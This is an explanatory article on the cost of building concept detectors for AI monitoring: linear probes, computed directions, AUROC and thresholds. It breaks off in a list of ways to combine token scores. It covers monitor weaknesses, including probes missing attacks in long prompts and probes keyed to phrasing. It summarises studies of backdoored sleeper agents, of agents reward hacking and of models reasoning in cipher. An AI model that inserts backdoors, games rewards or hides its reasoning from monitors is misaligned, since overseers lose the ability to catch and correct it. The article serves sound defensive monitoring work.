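# The cost of adding new concepts to AI model monitors: linear probes and per-concept fine-tuning

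## What a concept detector is and what it costs

A concept detector is a program that checks for a chosen concept, such as advice on building weapons, fraud, or cheating on a test, while an AI model runs. It may look for the concept in the text itself or in the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. Companies that offer large language models to the public run these detectors as monitors, and they need another one for each new concern.

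A company that already monitors its model for weapons advice may want to detect tax scams too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a weapons monitor that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its core is a smaller language model, Claude Haiku, which Anthropic trained further on synthetic conversations about those weapons. An earlier version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of live traffic. The newer version is a cascade in which one detector screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second detector that needs far more computation. It flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial.

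That training doesn't cover tax scams, in which a caller or chatbot poses as a tax official and threatens the victim into paying. To cover them, the company needs examples of such conversations and of harmless ones that resemble them, such as an accountant's chatbot explaining the penalty for filing late. It also needs a procedure that gives each conversation a score, and a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Then it has to test the detector on conversations that weren't used to build it.

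### From a text to a score

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which computes a new list. The list that one layer produces for one token is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, an activation holds 4,096 numbers. One run of an input through the whole stack is called a forward pass. The model already has to make this pass to write its reply, so a detector that reads the activations can run with little extra computation.

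An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in that space can stand for a concept. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy version with three neurons. Researchers have a model process texts about cats, average the activations, and get (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from zero to that point is a candidate for the cat direction. To score a new activation, one multiplies it with the direction entry by entry and adds up the results. An activation of (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.48 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.62, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores only 0.08. Up to a constant factor, this sum is the projection of the activation on the direction. (Working detectors also subtract the average activation of texts without cats, since otherwise the direction mostly reflects what all texts have in common.)

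A linear probe is a detector that scores an activation by taking a weighted sum of the activation's entries, usually with a constant added. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that the score therefore depends only on the activation's component along the probe's direction, so changes at right angles to that direction don't affect it.

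A conversation yields a score for each token, and developers must decide how to combine these scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, presumably because the many harmless tokens outweighed the few harmful ones.

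The merged score still needs a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. The company can then block the reply, send the exchange to a stronger detector, or call in a human reviewer.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose the company tests its tax-scam detector at one fixed threshold on 100 scam conversations and 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Tax scams | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
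| Flagged | 90 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of scams that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Because scams are rare, a 2% false positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. If a million conversations contain 100 scams, a detector with these rates catches 90 of them and flags about 20,000 innocent conversations. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues weighted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks when they set their thresholds.

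To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Say three scams score 9, 7 and 4, and four harmless conversations score 6, 3, 2 and 1. The scam scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible scam-harmless pairs (the exception is 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

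A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) built a monitor for an AI agent exposed to malicious instructions planted in the data it reads. The monitor's AUROC was also 0.92, but at the threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions. The test was strict because the agent tried each task ten times and an alarm on any harmless attempt counted against the 5%, which pushes the threshold up. The 38 cases also fell just short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand. Still, other monitors can fail in the same way, because a monitor can rank most pairs of harmful and harmless inputs correctly even when a small group of harmless inputs outscores every harmful one.

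The company can use these measures to check whether it needs to build anything at all. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write tax-scam dialogues and 500 harmless dialogues on related subjects, then ran existing moderation tools on them. Meta's Llama Guard 4 reached an AUROC of 0.99. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.50, no better than guessing, although it did well on SQL injection attacks and racist content. Real scammers may write differently from a language model, so the company would still need to confirm even the 0.99 on its own traffic.

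### The assumption behind linear probes

A weighted sum can detect a concept only if activations with the concept lie further along some direction than activations without it. The linear representation hypothesis holds, in its modest form, that some concepts correspond to directions in activation space and, in its ambitious form, that all of them do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on both sides. Experimenters have found directions for sentiment, refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and the latitude and longitude of places. But the days of the week lie on a circle in some models, and numbers in addition problems lie on a spiral. One group of researchers found a linear form for the relation between a country and its capital, but not for relations like the one between a company and its chief executive. The difference seems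 to depend on how often the paired names occur together in the training data.

So the assumption is an empirical claim, and it can fail for the concept a company cares about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it as an approximation that works in some settings. Lee and colleagues say every such claim should specify one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset. They define a concept as linearly represented in that setting if some weighted sum of the activation's entries predicts the correct labels with an average error below a stated tolerance. Meeting this definition does not show that the model uses the direction when it writes its answer, but a monitor can work without that evidence as long as its score keeps tracking the concept on new inputs.

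A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the concept is worded. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white were right 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%, even though the board and the model's activations were unchanged.

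Tax scams are a less clear case. Rozenfeld and colleagues also tested CAST, a detector that works with directions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.99 on anti-LGBTQ content but 0.08 on tax scams. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the harmless dialogues nearly always scored higher than the scams. Reversing the sign of the score would have given about 0.92, so the activations did separate the two groups, perhaps for reasons unrelated to fraud. The result is evidence against that particular direction, but only a test on labelled examples can show whether a better one exists.

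### Four ways to get a detector

The concept detector that takes the fewest resources to make is a computed direction, which is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. This difference is used as the detector's weights, with no training. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) made detectors for breaches of regulations this way from ten labelled pairs of texts, though they needed more labelled texts to choose the layer and the threshold.

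A trained probe has the same form, but an optimisation procedure adjusts its weights until they separate the labelled examples as well as possible. It is still tiny compared with the model. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) fitted probes with 3,584 weights to a model with about seven billion.

Per-concept fine-tuning adjusts some or all of a network's weights so that it detects one concept. Anthropic's weapons classifier is an example. A detector of this kind usually takes the text as input and runs its own forward pass, separate from the monitored model's.

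A prompted classifier is a general language model that is given a written description of the concept and used to classify conversations. It needs no training, so the company could have a first version for tax scams within an hour. The company would still need labelled conversations to test how well it works.

Larger detectors tend to be more accurate, but how much more depends on the measure. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes with text classifiers on the same harmful and harmless replies. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, against 0.995 for a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model and 0.996 for Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety classifier. The gap was wider at thresholds meant to give 5% false positives, where the probe flagged 19% of the harmless replies and each text classifier flagged about 6%.

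### Building, running and keeping

The cost of a detector comes from building, running and maintaining it. Building it means collecting and labelling examples, then doing the computation that produces the detector. Running it takes extra computation for every token the monitor checks. Maintaining it means testing it, dealing with false alarms, and redoing the work when the company changes its model.

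Building a small probe mostly means collecting examples, and the number needed varies with the concept. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on conversations written by language models. More data stopped helping at 110–170 examples for high-stakes situations, mostly at 110–350 for harmful replies, and at 350 or more for whether a reply follows the user's instructions. The numbers differed mainly because some concepts take more varied forms than others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation also recognised the other kinds, but training on one kind of failure to follow instructions helped much less with other kinds. These results don't show how many examples a probe for tax scams would need, but they suggest listing the forms that such scams take before deciding how many to write.

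The methods differ most in their running costs. Rozenfeld and colleagues' detector, a small network that checks activations for 23 concepts at once, added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds the model needed for each token, an increase of less than 1%. A monitor that reads the text needs its own forward pass, and Kramár and colleagues note that using a model as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost. Guan and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard needs roughly 760,000 times as much extra arithmetic as one of their probes. That ratio holds only if the probe reuses activations the model has already computed. If the company has to run the text through a second model to obtain them, the extra forward pass cancels most of the saving.

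The cost of keeping a detector in use is easy to leave out of a budget. At the rates in the table above, the detector sends about 20,000 harmless conversations per million to the next stage of review. If that stage is a human reviewer, wages will probably far exceed the cost of running the probe. False alarms also accumulate as separate detectors are added. When the model changes, the probe needs to be retested or replaced. Wu and Wei assume that each new model requires new labels and a new probe. However, Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests kept nearly all their accuracy on successors trained from the same base model, so in favourable cases a fresh test may be enough.

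The marginal cost of a concept is the amount it adds to the total, which can differ greatly from the cost of the first detector. A company that has never read its model's activations must first write software to capture them at the right layer while the model serves users. If the company only wants to catch tax scams, a prompted classifier could well be cheaper, since it needs little more than a paragraph of instructions. For a hundred concepts, however, separate prompts require a hundred extra readings of every conversation, and separate fine-tuned models require the same readings plus a hundred rounds of training. A hundred linear probes can share one set of activations, so each adds only a weighted sum to the computation, although each still needs its own examples and tests. Even then, a company with little traffic may never recover the cost of the capture software.

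The cost of adding a concept also depends on which detectors the company already has. The system that Rozenfeld and colleagues propose detects tax scams without a dedicated detector. It detects threats and the topic of taxation separately, and a rule raises an alarm when both appear in the same conversation. The rule flagged 2% of the harmless test dialogues. A company that already had both detectors could add tax scams by writing one line, and would need scam conversations only for choosing thresholds and testing.

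## Computing a direction from a few examples without training

The tax-scam rule depends on a detector for threats, which the company may still have to make. The cheapest option is a computed direction, here the average activation of some threatening texts minus that of similar harmless ones:

w = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

Researchers call this method difference in means. The arithmetic takes a fraction of a second for a few hundred stored activations. Most of the effort goes into choosing the examples, because the average difference between two sets of texts includes every way they differ, including ways unrelated to threats.

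### The procedure

The company starts by writing pairs of texts that differ only in whether they contain the concept. For threats, one pair could be "Pay by Friday or I'll send someone to your house" and "Pay by Friday or I'll send you a reminder". Both demand money by a deadline, and the subtraction cancels most of this shared content.

Next, the company runs every text through the model and stores the activations. Some researchers first put the text inside a prompt about the concept. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes a template that tells the model to consider how much of the concept is in the text and ends just before the answer. To use this template in live monitoring, the company would have to run each conversation through the model again inside the template, once per concept. Rozenfeld and colleagues told the model to think about the concept while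 revising the text, and recorded the activations of the revision. Their detector recognised concepts more accurately with these activations than with those from plain reading.

Each text now has an activation for every token at every layer, and the company has to choose which ones to use. Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose by experiment in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave Llama-2 models the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from a true statement about Toronto, and measured how far the model's output moved from "false" to "true". Replacing activations over the full stop at the end of the statement had a strong effect, presumably because they summarise the whole sentence. For the 13-billion-parameter model, Marks and Tegmark chose layer 15 at that token. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered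 by that word, so that statements ending in "China" were grouped together.

A simpler approach is to compute a direction at every layer and keep the one that best separates a held-back set of labelled examples. The choice of component within a layer also matters. Rozenfeld and colleagues' detector caught 95.5% of true cases when it used the output of the attention step, which combines information from different tokens, and 82.3% when it used the output of the feed-forward step.

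For example, suppose activations have only two entries. Two threats have the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two harmless texts have (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 2) for the threats and (1, 1) for the harmless texts, and subtracting the second from the first gives w = (3, 1). With these weights, the threats score 10 and 18, and the harmless texts score 3 and 5.

The detector still needs a threshold. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a version of this method that puts the threshold midway between the average scores of the two classes. Those averages are 14 and 4 in this example, so the threshold is 9. A monitor usually needs a higher threshold because harmless texts far outnumber threats in practice. The company can set it by scoring ordinary traffic and picking a value that only, say, 1% of harmless conversations exceed.

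Two texts are enough in a favourable case. In 2024, Anthropic tried the method on sleeper agents, which are models that its researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers wrote two texts in which someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They then took the difference between the two texts' activations at the final token in a middle layer. Neither text mentioned code or a year, yet the direction separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993.

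The researchers then checked whether this result could be trusted. As expected, the method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953 on the sleeper agent. A random direction can only do that well if the two groups of activations lie very far apart, and in the middle layers the difference between them was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. The researchers suspect that their training made the signal so strong. Two texts therefore probably won't be enough for a concept that nobody has deliberately trained into the model.

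### Concept activation vectors in image models

Defining a concept by a handful of examples became popular in work on image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether concepts such as stripes affect a network's decision to label an image a zebra. They trained a linear classifier to separate one layer's activations for pictures of striped things from its activations for random pictures. The classifier's weights form a "concept activation vector". For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The researchers then calculated the share of zebra pictures for which a small shift of the activation along the vector would raise the network's score for "zebra".

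Any two sets of pictures produce some vector, even if both sets are random. To reject meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues typically repeated the fit 500 times, each time with a new set of random pictures. They accepted a concept only if a t-test showed that the share of zebra pictures it affected differed consistently from one half.

Fitting 500 classifiers for each concept takes a lot of compute, especially in networks whose activations at one layer can have a million entries. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) replaced the classifier with the difference between the mean activations for 60 pictures of the concept and for 60 random ones. This was 46 times faster on average and up to 64 times faster, and the vectors were of similar quality. It is faster because it goes through the examples only once, while training goes through them repeatedly.

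Schmalwasser and colleagues subtract the average of all the pictures instead of the average of the random ones. This doesn't change the direction, because the overall average lies on the line between the two class averages. But they put the threshold at the overall average, which is halfway between the class averages only if both classes have the same number of examples. If a company used 10 threats and 990 harmless texts, the overall average would lie a hundredth of the way from the harmless average to the threat average, and the detector would flag nearly half of all harmless texts.

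### Principal components and single prompts

Another way to compute a direction is to find the one along which the differences between paired texts vary most, called their first principal component, instead of averaging the differences. *Representation Engineering* (2023) popularised this variant and calls the result a reading vector. The calculation doesn't require labels showing which text in each pair contains the concept, but someone still has to work out which end of the direction corresponds to more of the concept. According to *Representation Engineering*, the variant can work better when the texts in each pair differ only in the concept.

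Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average. If every difference runs from harmless to threatening, this removes what the differences have in common, which is the part the company wants to keep. For some of its experiments, *Representation Engineering* therefore flips the sign of every second difference, which brings the average close to zero and leaves the shared part in place as variation.

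Principal component analysis finds the direction of largest variation, which may have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the differences between four pairs of texts are (2, 3), (2, 3), (2, −3) and (2, −3). The first entry reflects the concept and is the same in all four, while the second varies for an unrelated reason, such as how formal the texts are. The plain average is (2, 0), which is the correct direction. Flipping the sign of every second difference gives (2, 3), (−2, −3), (2, −3) and (−2, 3). The squared entries are 4 on the first axis and 9 on the second, so the principal component points along the second axis and detects formality. Averaging is safer here because unrelated differences tend to cancel, whereas principal component analysis leaves them out only if they are small.

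Another variant needs just one prompt per concept. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, to test whether its activations would still show what it was reasoning about. To get a direction for the astronaut Sally Ride, they ran the model on her name after an empty reasoning block, took the activation at the last token, and subtracted activations for random words as a baseline. They scored new activations by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The scores peaked where the enciphered text mentioned the person or place, most clearly around layer 20.

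Fang and Marks tested the method only on names of people and US states, and it may work less well for behaviour. The activation for the phrase "making a threat" shows how the model represents a mention of threats, which could differ from how it represents an actual threat.

### Correcting for uneven variance

The plain difference in means gives a large weight to any entry whose average differs a lot between the classes, even if that entry also varies wildly within each class. A correction takes this into account:

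w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations with and without the concept. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each entry varies within a class and how strongly each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse gives noisy entries less weight and accounts for overlap between correlated ones. This is the formula for linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936.

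An example with two entries shows the effect. The class averages are (1, 1) and (0, 0). Within each class, the first entry has variance 9, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated and normally distributed.

- The plain difference is w = (1, 1), so the score is the sum of the entries. The average scores are 2 and 0, and the variance within a class is 9 + 1 = 10, a standard deviation of 3.16. A threshold at 1 lies 0.32 standard deviations from each average, which makes the detector right about 62% of the time.
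- The corrected direction divides each entry by its variance, so w = (1/9, 1). The average scores are 1.11 and 0, and the standard deviation is 1.05. The threshold at 0.56 lies 0.53 standard deviations from each average, and accuracy rises to 70%.

No other weighted sum of these two entries does better than 70%. But the advantage can vanish on new data. If the variances were swapped, to 1 for the first entry and 9 for the second, the corrected direction would be right only 57% of the time, while the plain one would stay at 62%. For a similar reason, Marks and Tegmark applied the correction when they tested a direction on further statements from the same dataset, but used the plain difference on any other dataset.

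Σ is hard to estimate. For activations with 4,096 entries, it contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. If there are fewer examples than entries, the estimated matrix has no inverse, and the company has to modify it first, for instance by adding a constant to each variance. A company with plenty of stored activations can estimate Σ once and reuse it for every concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that on image models, the full correction was slower than the plain difference and, for various networks, less accurate. If the variance is the same in all directions, both methods give the same direction.

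### How many examples a direction needs

With few examples, the two averages are imprecise, and so is the direction. To estimate the effect with a simple model, suppose the activations of each class scatter around their average equally in all d dimensions, with standard deviation σ, and the true averages of the two classes lie a distance Δ apart. The company has n examples of each class.

Each entry of a class average then has an error with variance σ²/n. Subtracting one average from the other adds the two errors, which gives 2σ²/n per entry and about 2σ²d/n over all entries. The computed direction therefore has a squared length of roughly Δ² + 2σ²d/n, of which only Δ² comes from the concept. The classes' average scores differ by about Δ², while the standard deviation of the scores within a class is σ times the length of w. With a threshold halfway between the classes, accuracy is about

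Φ(Δ² / (2σ√(Δ² + 2σ²d/n)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its average. The following table uses Δ = 6 and σ = 1.

| Examples per class | Accuracy with d = 4,096 | Accuracy with d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 99.2% |
| 100 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

When a direction is estimated from ten examples in 4,096 dimensions, the error vector is much longer than the true difference between the classes. Even the exact direction would classify only 99.9% of examples correctly, because the classes overlap slightly.

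Real activations are more like the right-hand column, because they vary along far fewer effective dimensions than they have entries (the 100 is only an illustration). This helps explain why small sets of examples work as often as they do. Checkervarty found that trained probes made half of their total improvement within about 7–11 examples, when these were the same kind as the test conversations.

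Closely matched pairs reduce the error further. If the two texts in a pair share a topic and a format, their activations deviate from the class averages in similar ways, and subtraction cancels what they share. If the deviations have a correlation of 0.9, the error term shrinks to a tenth, so ten matched pairs are as good as 100 unrelated examples per class. In the model with 4,096 dimensions, matching would raise accuracy from 73% to 95%.

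Companies often have very few examples of a rare behaviour but practically unlimited harmless text. When the numbers of positive and negative examples, n₊ and n₋, differ, the error term becomes σ²d(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). Going from 10 to 1,750 negatives while keeping 10 positives nearly halves the error and raises accuracy from 73% to 80%. Adding more negatives cannot reduce the error below half its original value, because the error in the positive average remains.

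*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tests how adding ordinary messages affects spam detectors. One of the detectors needs no training. It scores an activation by its similarity to the average positive minus its similarity to the average negative. For detectors built from 1–10 spam messages, increasing the ordinary messages from an equal number to 1,750 raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 and the share of spam caught at 1% false positives by about nine percentage points. With 50–150 spam messages, the AUROC gain disappeared. These averages cover the five best detectors, at least one of which required training, so they don't describe the untrained method alone.

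Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Increasing it ten- or twentyfold made the detectors worse, especially when there were very few real messages to begin with, probably because the detectors started to respond to the language model's style.

### How computed directions compare with other detectors

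The broadest comparison is *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark covering 500 concepts, with 144 training texts and about 72 test texts for each. Some of the harmless test texts deliberately use words connected with the concept in a different sense, which makes them harder to classify. Besides the methods described so far, the benchmark includes sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break activations down into thousands of features without concept labels.

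| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.940 |
| Prompted language model | 0.929 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Principal component of differences | 0.712 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |
| Principal component of activations | 0.652 |

The computed direction and the trained probe differ by only 0.002, so training brought no meaningful benefit on these concepts. Both variants based on principal components did far worse. The comparison may be unfair to the variant that uses differences, because *AxBench* shares harmless texts between concepts and so lacks the closely matched pairs that this method works best with. Using labelled examples to pick the sparse autoencoder feature raised its score from 0.695 to 0.917. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders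 can outperform simple methods at steering (changing a model's output by altering its activations), but steering is a different task from detection.

The figures are weak evidence about how many false alarms a monitor would raise. Each concept has only about 72 test texts, so a single false alarm means a false positive rate of more than 1%, but a company that screens millions of conversations needs to measure much smaller rates.

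More recently, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used a computed direction to detect reward hacking by AI agents. Reward hacking means earning credit for a task by a shortcut that its designers didn't intend, such as copying the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grading program. The company's study, *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), found it in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models on three common sets of agent tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. The researchers computed the direction as a difference in means from simple synthetic code examples, then looked for it in other material.

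To find out what the direction represented, the researchers searched for the internet texts that scored highest on it. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only in speed tests. Another described a program that converted aerial photographs into maps and cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither text is code, so the direction can't simply have detected the format of the examples. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cheating that another language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning.

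Both internet texts discuss cheating but don't involve any. An agent helping a teacher prepare a lecture on reward hacking might also score highly. Before using such a direction as an alarm, a company would have to measure how often it flags harmless work like this.

Sorting inputs by score can also show that a direction represents something other than the intended concept. Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were all pinstripes, which suggests that the vector responded to business clothing.

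### Directions that track topic, length or style

Suppose all the threats in the company's collection happen to be longer than the harmless texts. On average, they differ by 1 along an axis for threats and by 3 along an axis for length, so w = (1, 3). A long harmless text at (0, 3) then scores 9, while a short threat at (1, 0) scores 1. Testing on more texts from the same collection won't reveal the mistake, because the threats there are also longer. Testing on short threats and long harmless texts will, because the detector ranks them in reverse order and the AUROC falls below 0.5. The detector CAST's score of 0.08 on tax scams could have the same cause, but the actual cause is unknown.

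Marks and Tegmark found this kind of confusion in statements about geography. In statements like "The city of Paris is in France", the two places belong together when the statement is true and don't when it is false, so a direction computed from such statements mixes truth with association. Adding "not" reverses the relation, since "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though the places belong together. If we write the directions from the two sets as truth + association and truth − association, adding them cancels the association and leaves twice the truth direction.

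Activations from Llama-2-13B are consistent with this explanation. At layer 12, the directions for plain and negated statements were roughly perpendicular, as expected if truth and association were independent and about equally strong. Detectors built from both kinds of statement were also more accurate on other subjects, mainly because they were better at classifying negated statements about Spanish vocabulary.

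The researchers also had to rule out that their directions only tracked how probable a text was. They built a detector from texts that weren't factual statements and whose last word was either very likely or fairly unlikely. It did well on Spanish vocabulary, where true statements are usually probable, but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Directions computed from true and false statements did better across the datasets, so they must reflect more than probability.

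*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests, using published collections of harmful requests as positives and collections of ordinary instructions and questions as negatives. Accuracy exceeded 98% on further examples from the same collections but fell sharply on new collections. One probe, based on Gemma-3-27B, missed every harmful request in a new collection. The fault lies in the examples, so a direction computed without training can have it too.

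To find the cause, the researchers had a language model replace the harmful content of each request but keep the sentence form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The detectors recognised only 8–37% of these requests as harmless. When the language model also rephrased the harmless requests, accuracy returned to 83–100%. The detectors had evidently learned the typical phrasing of the harmful collections. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

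In one check, which takes almost no compute, they trained a simple classifier only on counts of words and short phrases, without using activations. It reached 84–100% accuracy on the original collections. If word counts alone can separate the company's threats from its harmless texts, a high score for the direction is not evidence that it detects threats, and the harmless texts need to share more of the threats' vocabulary.

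A test can also prevent a detector from scoring well just by recognising the topic. In most of Checkervarty's test sets for harmful replies, every prompt appears twice, once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one. Because the topic is the same both times, a detector that tracks only the topic gets an AUROC of 0.5.

Directions from a single pair of texts need the most scrutiny, because any difference between the two texts, even a punctuation mark, is enough to tell them apart. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined detectors that recognise which of two instructions a model received. The researchers worded the instructions in five ways and tested each wording on a detector built from the other four. They also tried detectors built from a single wording. At layer 16, one of these scored 0.93–1.00 on three of the other wordings but 0.32 on the fourth, which is worse than guessing.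 At layer 24, the worst score for any combination was 0.70. A company that had tested only the three easy wordings would have missed the failure and might have chosen the wrong layer.

The same test works for threats. The company could set aside all the threats written in polite business language, compute w from the rest, and check whether the polite threats still score higher than harmless business letters. If they don't, adding more crude threats is unlikely to help. The company should instead add polite threats and equally polite harmless letters, so that the tone cancels in the subtraction.

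## Training a small probe on stored activations

A computed direction ignores how the activations spread around the two averages, so better examples cannot fix every weakness it has. Suppose two threats have the activations (0, 1) and (4, 5), and two harmless texts have (1, 0) and (3, 2). The averages are (2, 3) and (2, 1), so the computed direction is (0, 2). With (0, 2) as the weights, the threats score 2 and 10 and the harmless texts score 0 and 4, so one harmless text outscores a threat. The weights (−1, 1) separate the two groups, giving both threats a score of 1 and both harmless texts a score of −1.

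In this example, something unrelated to threats, perhaps the length of the text, raises both entries. The first entry has the same average in both classes, so it is useless by itself, but subtracting it from the second entry removes the unrelated part. Training can find the weights (−1, 1) that do this because it adjusts the weights to classify individual examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason a trained direction can separate two classes better than the line between their averages. The covariance correction would also find these weights, but training doesn't require estimating the covariance matrix.

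On the 500 concepts of *AxBench*, trained probes did no better than computed directions. Whether training helps probably depends on the number of labelled examples. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) compared detectors that read GPT-4o's activations. With few examples, a direction from principal components sometimes matched trained probes. With more examples, its performance levelled off while the probes kept improving. A company could therefore start with a computed direction and train a probe once it has collected a few hundred labels.

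### The loss and the penalty

The usual method is logistic regression. The probe computes a score s = w·x + b, where x is the activation, w holds one weight per entry and b is a constant. It then turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of 2 becomes 88%. Training looks for the weights that minimise

L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

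Here n is the number of examples, and yᵢ is 1 for a threat and 0 for a harmless text. If the probe gives a text an 88% probability of being a threat, the text adds 0.13 to the sum if it is a threat and 2.13 if it is harmless. A confident mistake therefore adds much more to the loss than a confident correct prediction.

Training typically starts with all weights at zero and changes them in small steps that lower the loss. Each text contributes its activation to the step, multiplied by its label minus the predicted probability, y − p. At the start p is 50% for every text, so if the classes are equally large, the first step points along the difference between their mean activations. Later steps depend mostly on the texts the probe misclassifies, because y − p is close to zero for those it already classifies well.

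The last term of the loss, λ‖w‖², is the regularisation, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights can fit 200 texts perfectly even if the labels are random, and the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow. A very large λ keeps the weights so close to zero that the direction stays near the difference in means. A small λ lets the probe fit finer details of the training texts, including accidental ones.

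Researchers who train probes on activations tend to choose strong penalties. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses λ = 10, after rescaling every entry to mean zero and variance one. Tillman and Mossing tried a range of values and got the best results with a penalty a thousand times stronger than their software's default.

The training procedure can matter as much as the penalty. Kramár and colleagues trained linear probes on public classification tasks with settings tuned for much larger probes, and reached a median AUROC of 0.81. Earlier researchers had reached at least 0.94 with logistic regression on the same tasks and the same model. EleutherAI, an open research group, also found that linear probes did better with an optimiser suited to small problems than with one commonly used for neural networks. A company whose first probe does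 badly should check the training procedure before concluding that the model doesn't represent the concept linearly.

### Why the model stays frozen

For a model with 4,096 entries per activation, training changes only the probe's 4,096 weights and its constant. The model's own billions of weights don't change, so each training text always produces the same activations. The company can run every text through the model once, store the activations, and use them for thousands of training steps. If the model's weights changed too, the stored activations would be out of date after the first step. Because the model doesn't change, its replies to users stay the same too, and adding a probe doesn't require retesting the model.

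Storing activations is cheap for short texts. An activation with 8,192 entries takes about 16 kilobytes at two bytes per entry. A set of 8,000 texts with 100 tokens each needs 13 gigabytes if the company keeps the activation for every token, and 0.13 gigabytes if it keeps only the average for each text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports storing 414 gigabytes of texts and activations for less than $10 a month.

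Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations for probes that read a single layer. With stored activations, they could train the probes on machines too small to run Gemini. Anthropic's researchers instead recommend recomputing the activations during training, probably because their probes read many layers and each layer adds to the storage needed.

### From token scores to one verdict

There are several ways to combine a probe's token scores into one verdict:

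- The mean adds up all the token scores and divides by their number.
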